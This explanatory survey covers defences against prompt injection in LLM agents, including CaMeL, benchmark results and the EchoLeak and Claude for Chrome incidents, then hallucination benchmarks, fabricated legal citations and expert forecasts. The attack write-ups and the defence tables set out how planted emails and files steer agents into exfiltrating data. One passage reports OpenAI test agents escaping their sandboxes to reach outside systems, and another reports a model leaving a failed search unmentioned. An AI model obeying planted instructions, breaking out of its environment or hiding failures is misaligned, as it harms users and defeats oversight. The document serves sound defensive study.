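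An agent that reads email is a deputy of the same kind. It has its user's permissions, but strangers' text can influence how it uses them. This suggests that a model reading a stranger's text should have only the stranger's privileges. A job applicant can't send email from the recruiter's account, so a model that has just read the applicant's CV shouldn't be able to either. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state a similar principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, which is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

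Taken literally, the privilege rule would stop an assistant from answering any email it had read. One way to avoid this is to have one model do the reading and give the permissions to another.

### One email task through CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents CaMeL, which works this way. CaMeL extends a two-model design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains the system with the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Suppose an attacker wrote that email and included an order to forward the whole inbox and a false address for Bob.

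1. A planning model sees the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python, roughly like this:

```
email = get_last_email()
address = reader("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(address, "Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it with its source. The planning model never sees the text.
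3. A second model, the reader, receives the email and returns an address. The attacker may well fool this model, but it has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only something in the form of an email address. The order to forward the inbox has no effect because the program has no step that forwards anything.
4. The interpreter labels the address as derived from the email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks its policy for that tool, which allows only trusted recipients. The false address isn't one, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

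Willison's original design had no equivalent of the last two steps, so it would have sent the reminder to the attacker. In DeepMind's example, the message includes a document, which makes the mistake more serious.

Like Google's TrustedSqlString type, the labels record where a value came from. If the interpreter works correctly, a stranger's text can't add a step to the plan, however persuasive it is. The text can still change the values the plan uses, and the policies only limit the damage from that. For example, if the false address belonged to another of the user's contacts, the reminder would go to the wrong person.

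### Tasks lost on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging program Slack. Testers run each task with and without an injection planted in the data. The table's first two rows come from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), which measured the undefended agent and copied CaMeL's row from its designers. The third row is a rerun in *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence. The last two rows combine results from reruns using two newer models in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), on the banking tasks only.

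| System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, GPT-4o | 57.7% | 83.0% |
| CaMeL, GPT-4o | 0% | 53.6% |
| CaMeL, *SecureClaw* rerun | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| CaMeL without policies, banking | 5 of 622 | 66 of 96 (69%) |
| CaMeL with policies, banking | 0 of 588 | 36 of 96 (38%) |

CaMeL stopped every attack but failed to finish many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw*'s own system completed 59 of the 97 tasks, twice as many as CaMeL, with a low rate of successful attacks. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. With injections present, however, it completed more tasks than the undefended GPT-4o agent (54.5% against 50.0%), because an agent working on the attacker's task often leaves the user's unfinished.

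The banking reruns help to explain the loss. Separating the planner from the reader alone stopped over 99% of attacks. Garby and colleagues point out that about two thirds of the benchmark's attacks need a tool that would never appear in the plan for the user's task. Adding the policies stopped the remaining five attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The policies added little protection in these tests, but they would matter more against an attacker who knew about the separation and concentrated on the values that only the policies protect.

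AgentDojo's attacks are too weak to show whether CaMeL is secure. Bhagwatkar and colleagues put an ordinary language model between the tools and the agent and told it to delete anything suspicious. This filter also cut the attack success rate to 0%, and GPT-4o still completed 74% of its tasks. They concluded that the benchmark was too easy. Such a filter can make mistakes, whereas CaMeL's interpreter follows a fixed rule, but a score of zero doesn't reveal that difference. As with the filter that enforces output formats, the argument about how CaMeL works is a better reason to trust it than its score.

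### Successors, and holes in the boundary

That argument assumes that the interpreter is correct, but Garby and colleagues found places where it isn't. In one, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false only if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL labels the variable as secret when it changes. If the balance is high, the variable doesn't change and stays public, even though its value reveals that the balance isn't low. Researchers have known about this kind of leak for decades.

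Garby and colleagues therefore wrote their own interpreter and proved its security properties with the proof checker Lean. An agent built on it, Randori, resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks. When it was not under attack, it completed 65% to 75% of those tasks, about as many as CaMeL completed without its policies.

Another weakness appears when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) linked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the records, one coordinated and one sent messages. The coordinator put the summary into its request to the sending agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The sending agent therefore trusted an instruction hidden in the records and also sent the details to an outside address.

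The repair is much like a parameterised query. The coordinator sends its instruction through one channel and the data through another, and the next agent's planner receives only the instruction. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with the two channels. The drop from 0.2% to zero matters because an attacker who knew about the weakness could target it every time.

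The repaired system also completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. Better planners probably write programs that handle more situations. But they can't complete a task that the policies forbid, which may be why CaMeL lost so many banking tasks even with newer models.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), another successor to CaMeL, checks the entire plan before the agent acts. For instance, a company might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect the missing approval only at the last step, after spending time and money on the others. CaMeLoT detects it at the start and sends the plan back to the planner for another attempt. It sometimes rejects safe plans because it also checks paths through the program's loops that would never occur in practice.

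### Simpler designs and narrower agents

Developers don't need a custom interpreter to set a boundary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, and each gives up some flexibility:

| Design | How it works | What the agent can't do | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Anything that isn't on the list | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
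| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything | Change its plan | Alter the contents of an action |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't split up by document | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual model | A reader without tools handles the text, and the planner moves the results around unseen | React to what the text says | Falsify the results |
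| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Anything the program didn't foresee | Alter the data in the program |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Take the user's wording into account | Influence the step before the deletion |

The recruiter could use map-reduce. A separate copy of the model would read each CV and return only a score for each requirement, and ordinary software would add up the scores and rank the candidates. A doctored CV could raise its own score but couldn't lower anyone else's or trigger an invitation. The recruiter could no longer ask which two candidates might work well together, because no copy would see both CVs.

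Even a short list of permitted actions can allow too much. An assistant that may only find and move files could still move private ones to a public folder. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on today's kind of model can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for particular jobs. This advice is sensible for a furniture shop's chatbot, but many people want an assistant because it isn't limited to one job.

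### When the data itself is false

CaMeL doesn't solve the problem of the forged refund request. If a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill and an attacker has sent a forged bill with a different account number, the agent follows its original plan and pays the attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists such corrupted actions among the problems that would remain after separating instructions from data.

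Both successful attacks on Randori were of this type. The user had asked the agent to read a bill from a text file and pay it, and the attacker had replaced the file. The CaMeL paper describes the same case and places it outside what the system is meant to prevent. A policy could allow payments only to known accounts, but then somebody would have to approve every new one. Tracking the source of the account number would not reveal the attack, because a genuine number would also come from the bill.

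*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists other unsolved problems, including who writes the policies. A phone app does roughly the same thing every day, so its developer can list in advance the permissions it needs. But an agent's task changes with every request, and users state their wishes in ordinary language. A language model could translate "don't share anything sensitive" into formal rules, but nobody has a reliable way to check the translation.

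Labels also spread. When a model reads five documents and writes a paragraph, the software can't determine which documents influenced the paragraph, so it has to give the paragraph the labels of all five. After a few such steps, nearly everything has every label, and the policies either block most actions or need constant exceptions.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office documents and email. techyes' *Security researchers found a zero-click vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the attacker only had to send a normal-looking email that instructed Copilot to collect sensitive information from the victim's account and pass it on. The victim didn't need to click on anything. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it, and nobody is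 known to have used it in a real attack.

Copilot was a confused deputy because it used the victim's access to private files on behalf of the email's sender. The privilege rule would have stopped the theft, since the sender had no right to see those files. A rule that nothing derived from private files may leave the company without approval would also have stopped it, provided the rule covered every way out. Data can leave without anyone sending a message, for example when software displaying an answer automatically loads a picture from an outside address.

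Neither rule would have stopped Copilot from treating the email as trustworthy. It could still have given its user a false summary or hidden an important message. The privilege rule would also have removed a useful feature, because people want Copilot to use their own files when answering outside emails.

Researchers kept finding leaks of this kind after Microsoft's fix. The Next Web groups EchoLeak with two later attacks on Copilot, Reprompt and SearchLeak, both of which required the victim to click once. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported another, CoSnitch, which Microsoft also patched. On 5 December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods under the name ReLeak. More leaks may be turning up because more researchers are looking for them, but Microsoft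 seems to have been fixing individual leaks while this kind of leak persists.

### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

The July 2026 case involves Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model act in a user's browser. The firm Manifold Security showed that another extension could make it start tasks the user hadn't requested. In May, after an earlier flaw, Anthropic had limited outside callers to a fixed set of tasks. According to The Hacker News (2026), any extension that could run a script on Claude's website could still start those tasks.

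*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Claude for Chrome waited for a click before it began any of nine tasks, including reading the user's Gmail, documents and calendar, but never checked whether the click was real. TechRadar reported that the flaw could still be exploited on 7 July.

This was a confused deputy but not a prompt injection, because nobody had to fool the model with text. CaMeL wouldn't have helped, since its planner would have accepted the forged request as the user's own, but a check on the click would have helped. The May restriction had still reduced the damage, because an attacker could only choose from nine tasks instead of giving Claude any instruction they wanted.

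In the default mode, the user also had to approve each task. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in that mode and 9.6 if the user had turned off approval. The fixed list and the approval box each gave partial protection, and the forged click got past only one of the checks that should have protected the user.

Boundaries can also fail when there is no outside attacker. During OpenAI's internal tests, agents doing evaluation tasks escaped their isolated environments through a shared service for downloading software. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to a badly built boundary. The environments blocked direct connections to the internet, but the download service could make connections for the agents. That explanation fits the facts, and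 it means that a boundary has to withstand attacks by the model inside it as well as attacks through text from outsiders.

### How many products have such a boundary

There seems to be no public count of commercial agents that separate planning from reading. The nearest evidence is a review by Adversa AI, a security vendor, of 100 agents in commercial use. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reports that only 11% withstood a single hostile document, and that coding agents and agents that operate a computer were the most exposed. A security vendor has reason to find weaknesses, and an agent might withstand the attack because its model is well trained, not because it has a boundary. Still, 11% would be surprisingly low if most products had a working boundary.

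Many products have weaker boundaries. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines permission rules with an optional sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The rules have also had gaps. An earlier version required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown sites but allowed one network command without asking, and researchers used that command to extract a developer's secret keys.

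Full separation takes more work. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), which compared several defences, left CaMeL out of one benchmark because it needs its own interpreter and policies written for each set of tasks. A company would have to do the same work for each product. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL treats everything the user types as trusted, although users sometimes paste in text from a stranger's website. Users can't add the protection themselves. Willison notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that CaMeL and the six designs are for developers and do nothing for people who use the finished products.

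### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL works best when the user's request already contains the plan, as "send Bob a reminder" does. When the user asks an agent to "sort out whatever the landlord is asking for", nobody can write the steps before reading the landlord's email. The same problem arises when programmers expect a coding agent to read a manual and then do what it says.

One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. In Garby and colleagues' reruns, CaMeL's planner wrote a program with a branch for every available tool and used the file's contents to select among them. This satisfied the rule that the plan must come first, but it gave whoever wrote the file control over all the tools. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies switched off.

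Randori deals with such tasks by letting the planner declare in advance that it will trust a particular piece of data for a particular purpose. This raised the number of completed tasks from 30 to 36 out of 48 with one model and from 26 to 31 with another. But both successful attacks on Randori depended on such a declaration. When Garby and colleagues removed the option, the interpreter blocked the attack, but the user's task also became impossible.

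Agents that operate a computer through its screen constantly face this problem because they need to see the screen before they can choose where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planner write its program once, before it sees the screen, and uses a second model to find the buttons. This took about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. An advertisement that imitated a cookie notice could still mislead the agent, and an extra check caught only some versions of the attack. Combining several checks raised token use to about 6.6 times that of an undefended agent, and a different visual attack still got past them.

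### Approval boxes

When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, the system usually asks the user. This works for rare questions that are easy to judge, such as whether to send a contract to an address the user has never written to, but it works badly when the user has to approve fifty computer commands a day without understanding them. The CaMeL paper lists user fatigue among the system's limitations, and Willison adds that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message when jet-lagged.

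Attackers can also deceive users who read carefully. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe emails that carry stolen data in invisible characters, so the user approves a message that looks harmless. An approval box is closer to phishing training than to a security key, because it depends on the user noticing the deception.

Stricter policies make an agent ask for approval more often, and people become less careful as the requests increase. A developer can reduce the requests by allowing more actions without approval or by limiting what the agent can do. The second option is safer, but if the agent can't send email, users have to send it themselves.

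### Boundaries and jailbreaks

Security boundaries do stop some attacks by users. For example, a shop can limit its chatbot's access to the orders of the customer who has logged in. That customer may still persuade the chatbot to try to cancel somebody else's order, but the database will reject the request.

In most jailbreaks the harm is in the answer itself, so there is no later payment or email for a policy to block. CaMeL's rules depend on where a value came from and where it is going. In a jailbreak, as in an ordinary conversation, the request comes from the user and the answer goes back to the user, so these rules provide no basis for blocking the answer.

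## Measurements of hallucination in tests and in use

Security boundaries, which can stop a fooled model from paying a stranger, can't prevent hallucinations such as a wrong birthday. Hallucination is easier to measure than the other two failures because usually nobody is adapting an attack to the test. But "hallucination rate" has several definitions, and one current model has a rate of 22% by one and 69% by another on the same questions.

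### Four kinds of test

The oldest kind of test consists of short factual questions that the model must answer from memory. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 questions, each with a single right answer, such as a name or a date. OpenAI looked for questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that a model is wrong about 60% of what people ordinarily ask.

A second kind of test penalises wrong answers. The best known is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other companies' models. The current version, described in the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics and does not allow search. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and "I don't know" scores zero.

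Other tests give the model a document and check whether its summary or answer adds anything the document doesn't support. Vectara, which sells search software, publishes one. Artificial Analysis runs another on legal work, where a single material fabrication results in a score of zero for the whole task.

The fourth kind uses real conversations. OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations in which users reported a factual error, has a new model answer instead, and counts the mistakes. These conversations are much harder than average, and OpenAI warns against reading the results as everyday error rates.

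Models rank differently on different hallucination tests. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* reports that GPT-5.5 hallucinated less often than Claude Opus 4.7 on Vectara's test (9.3% versus 12.0%) but scored lower on AA-Omniscience (20 points versus 26). Staying faithful to a given text, which Vectara tests, seems to be a different skill from knowing when to say "I don't know," which AA-Omniscience tests.

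### When "I don't know" earns credit

Suppose two invented models, Bold and Cautious, answer the same 100 questions:

| | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 52 |
| Wrong | 38 | 10 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 38 |
| Right minus wrong | 22 | 42 |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 39% | 16% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 95% | 21% |

Bold scores higher if only right answers count, but Cautious scores higher if each wrong answer loses a point. They tie when the penalty is 8/28 of a point, or about 0.29, so even a mild penalty can change the order.

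OpenAI's 2025 companion article on hallucination compares two models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. The newer model would rank slightly lower on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers.

The last row of the table, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, can rise even when a model improves. If Cautious learned the answers to 30 of the questions it now declines, it would get 82 right and still get 10 wrong, but its rate would rise from 21% to 56%. A very low rate also doesn't necessarily mean a model is good. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined nearly everything.

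### Rates across model generations

Without search, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly in 2024, and GPT-4.5 answered 63% correctly in early 2025. When the newer AA-Omniscience benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. The top score was 33 by the spring of 2026, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 44 in September, for GPT-6 Astra.

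That series ended in October, when Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones for version 1.1. It warns that the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so how each model got its score can be worked out from the published figures. The shares below are calculated from figures that Artificial Analysis published in the spring and September, and from the autumn results in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. They are rounded, and "not answered" includes partial answers.

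| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 gives fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.5 mainly because it can recall more facts. It still answers nine in ten questions, and when it lacks the answer, it usually guesses. Gemini 4 Carbon recalls fewer facts, or at least gives fewer correct answers, but it declines over a third of the questions and is wrong on only one in twenty. For every 100 questions, a user who switched from Fable 5.1 to Carbon would lose about 9 right answers and avoid about 17 wrong ones. Switching would therefore help users who don't check the answers, though perhaps not those who do.

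Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate among the large models, 4% by Artificial Analysis' definition. But its net score is at most 46, since it isn't in the top three. With so few wrong answers, it can have got no more than about 48% right, so it must have left around half of the questions unanswered.

OpenAI's own figures are mostly relative. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records that GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged.

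A model's claims can become more accurate while nearly as many of its answers contain an error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the larger GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. An answer with ten independent claims, each with a 5% chance of being false, would have a 40% chance of containing at least one error. If the error rate fell by 23%, to 3.85%, but the answer grew to 13 claims, the chance would still be 40%.

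OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes a launch table that gives GPT-6 Astra 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures probably measure false claims about the model's own capabilities rather than factual errors in general. The accompanying text describes an evaluation of such claims on which Astra was three times less likely to err, and 12.2 is about three times 4.2.

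The published rate also changed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found archived copies of the page that gave 4.2% at first, 2% about three hours later, and 4.2% again by the next evening. OpenAI attributed such changes to ordinary variation between test runs. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card didn't give the number of test items. Whatever the reason, the rate for the same model changed within about a day by as much as it does with some new models.

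### Search, citation checks and trained doubt

Web search makes models much more accurate on short factual questions. GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA correctly from memory, and OpenAI reported 90% in 2025 for a version that could search the web. The test favors search because its writers had to supply a web page supporting each answer, but many everyday questions can also be answered from a web page.

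Retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, helps less when the answer requires interpretation. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Varun Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to commercial research tools with retrieval. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. These figures include answers that cited a real source for a claim the source didn't support.

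Two tools with the same hallucination rate can differ greatly in usefulness. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 17% of the questions, but Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers or none to over 60%. These are products from 2024, and comparing them with GPT-4 isn't a clean test of retrieval because they also differed from it in other ways.

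Search can also fail without the user noticing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models got a task that needed a search, but the search tool didn't work. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave the failure unmentioned.

Citation checking needs less experimental support because it uses ordinary software. The Free Law Project, a US non-profit, offers a service that compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. The database may lack a real case, so a flag doesn't prove that a citation was invented, and a tool that hid all unmatched citations would also hide some good ones.

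Developers can also train a model to report how confident it is. Mehul Damani and colleagues did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) with a small open model that gave each answer together with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. A right answer earned $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one $-q^2$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2,$$

which is highest when $q = p$, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating. The comparison was a model trained in the usual way, with a reward only for being right. On questions that required combining facts from several articles, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03, and accuracy hardly changed.

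This training doesn't remove any answers by itself. Some correct answers are lost when a developer sets a confidence threshold and withholds answers below it, but an accurate confidence score at least lets the developer choose how many to give up.

### Invented citations in court

In June 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database by Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, lists ten fabricated cases for that brief. The database collects such decisions from around the world and generally includes one only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material.

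The database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Hallucinations have also appeared in legal decisions. In April 2026, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that didn't exist.

The number of decisions involving AI-faked cases seems to have started falling. At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712, about 90% of them from that year. Charlotin's quarterly counts for 2026 are 462, 435, 376 and, for the unfinished fourth quarter, 117, which would reach about 200 at the same pace. Charlotin credits the decline mainly to better models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinated filings a major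 problem. He has built a tool for checking references, so he has no obvious reason to play the problem down.

But recent quarters may be incomplete. The four counts add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. That is a third more than the 712 known at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have kept finding older decisions long after the courts issued them. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 also grows by a third, it will reach about 500, more than the first quarter has now. The decline could therefore be much smaller than it looks. Courts also take time to respond to a filing, so some of the 2026 decisions concern text from older models.

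Britain shows no decline yet. The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 76 confirmed and suspected UK cases by early September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). These numbers are small and also depend on when Lee finds a case.

### Invented references in research papers

Scientific references can be audited on a much larger scale because software can look them up without relying on a judge to flag them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. References to works that don't exist rose sharply after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 such references in 2025 alone.

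That is about one in 750 of the references audited, and the share for 2025 must be higher, since the 111 million include references from other years. The invented references were spread thinly across many papers. They were more common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and in papers whose wording suggested AI help, which supports the view that models are the cause. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of the invented references in screening.

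### How counts can rise while rates fall

The number of false statements that reach a court or a journal depends on more than the model:

$$\text{published errors} = \text{uses} \times \text{errors per use} \times \text{share that nobody catches}.$$

Suppose that over a year the use of AI triples, the error rate halves, and the share of errors that people miss before publication rises from 20% to 30%. The number of published errors then increases by a factor of $3 \times 0.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$, even though the models make errors half as often.

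Use of AI has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of the law students working at firms over the summer used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. It is harder to establish whether people check its answers less, but they have reasons to. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, 2026) points out that people tend to trust polished answers, and that checking can take up the time the tool saved. A person who has found nothing wrong in the last fifty answers probably won't read the next one very carefully. People who write about AI for a living also fail to check carefully, and one reporter lost his job over invented quotations in an article about an AI agent.

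So the growth in court cases up to 2025 doesn't show that models were getting worse. If the fall in 2026 lasts, either errors per use or the share of errors that nobody catches must have dropped faster than use grew. The counts can't distinguish between the two, and lawyers who have read about their colleagues' fines may simply be checking more.

### What software can check

For each false statement, the useful question is the one that predicted the fate of old software bugs, namely whether a machine can test for it. The rows on case law below follow Hicks, and the others apply the same idea:

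| False statement | What can catch it | What gets past |
|---|---|---|
| A court case or article that doesn't exist | A lookup in a database | Real works missing from the database cause false alarms |
| A software package that doesn't exist | A lookup in the package registry | A harmful package that someone has registered under the invented name |
| An invented quotation from a real source | A search of the source's text | A real quotation taken out of context |
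| A real case that a later court has overturned | A citator, a service that tracks later rulings | Rulings that the citator has missed or misread |
| A real source cited for something it doesn't support | A careful reader | Whatever the reader misses |
| A wrong summary of a document | A careful reader, or another model | Whatever the reader or model misses |

When a model recommends a software package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and fill the package with malicious code. A check that the package exists will then pass. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% of those that open models recommended. Further training cut one small model's rate from 16% to under 3%, but also made the model noticeably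 worse at writing code.

Lawyers can check quotations but often miss false ones, because they may stop after confirming that the case exists. A US federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that hallucination in legal filings now often takes the form of false quotations or misstated law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

Fabrications were still more common than these subtler errors in the decisions recorded in the spring of 2026, which suggests that lookups weren't yet removing the invented cases. Of the 50 most recent decisions in a copy of the database that Charlotin published in May, 42 involved something fabricated, usually a case that didn't exist. Six involved only false quotations or misrepresented sources, and two had no category. The sample favours fabrications, since an opponent can expose a missing case in a minute but has to read a real one to show that it was misrepresented.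 In three of the 50, the database lists a commercial legal research product as the tool.

### What has nearly disappeared

Errors about widely recorded facts are the closest to being eliminated. Artificial Analysis had to discard questions because models had stopped getting them wrong. Models can also avoid errors about less famous subjects. Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on his own biography and found no false statements from several of them, including the whole GPT-5 family. However, the test covered only one person, and a model that writes little about someone has few chances to make errors.

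Citations to non-existent works could nearly disappear wherever software looks up each one before the user sees it. The lookup is free, but the lawyer or litigant has to choose to run it, much as a WordPress developer has to choose to use a parameterised query. Three years after the first famous case, these citations are still the most common kind of hallucination in court. People without a lawyer account for most of the cases and are also the least likely to know that the lookup exists.

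Wrong summaries of real documents are still common. Vectara's rates of around 10% are for a task in which the model is given the source, so neither more knowledge nor a better search engine would help.

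## Expert forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

Tests and measurements describe existing models, so forecasts for the next ten years also require judgement. Most published forecasts about the three failures concern prompt injection, and the pessimistic ones rely on the same argument.

### Why many experts expect prompt injection to last

In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. Parameterised queries work because a database engine handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model handles everything as one sequence of tokens. Developers can train the model to favour instructions or mark some of the text as data, but the underlying technology still doesn't separate the two. If an organisation can't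 tolerate the remaining risk in a particular job, it should perhaps not use a language model for it.

This forecast is about guarantees. It would still be correct if only one attack in a billion worked.

The British centre's advice in 2026 is consistent with this. In May, it joined the Australian Cyber Security Centre and several other allied agencies in telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*). In August, after several incidents with agents, the British centre published interim advice not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model (reported in Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). Its formal guidance is still to come.

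OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its Atlas browser, in which an agent can click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'". In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a planted email got it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

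OpenAI is still optimistic about reducing the risk. It has trained a model to invent attacks. The model can test each one in a simulator and read the agent's private reasoning before trying again. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, and OpenAI hopes this advantage will let it find most attacks first and train the agent to resist them. But an outsider needs only one attack that OpenAI has missed.

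Ariel Fogel works for the AI security firm Pillar Security and contributes to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports that Fogel, too, blames prompt injection on the single token sequence, but is wary of the usual boundaries. Lists of pre-approved commands have sometimes helped attackers, because the commands they needed were already on the list.

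In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan write that resistance to injection "requires fundamental advances in AI science". But they call some of the weakness, such as overconfidence, a choice made in training, and they admit that nobody knows whether an immune model is possible. They compare the model with a drive-through worker whose customer orders a burger and the contents of the till. The worker knows what is normal in the job and can stop to ask the manager, so doesn't hand over the money. Schneier and Raghavan also describe a scammer who phoned fast-food managers, posed as a police officer and persuaded them to strip-search employees. A model with human judgement would presumably still get fooled sometimes.

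### Permissions and new designs

Joseph Thacker, who earns money by reporting security bugs to companies, argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that about 95% of the time the real flaw is what the application lets the model do. For example, if an email assistant stops loading pictures from unknown sites, attackers lose one way to steal the user's messages, even if the model can still be tricked.

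The 95% figure is an impression, not a count. Thacker also concedes that some cases are hard to fix, such as a model that reads security logs and raises alerts. Text planted in the logs could stop it from reporting a break-in, and the only outside check would be a person reviewing every alert, which would defeat the purpose of the model.

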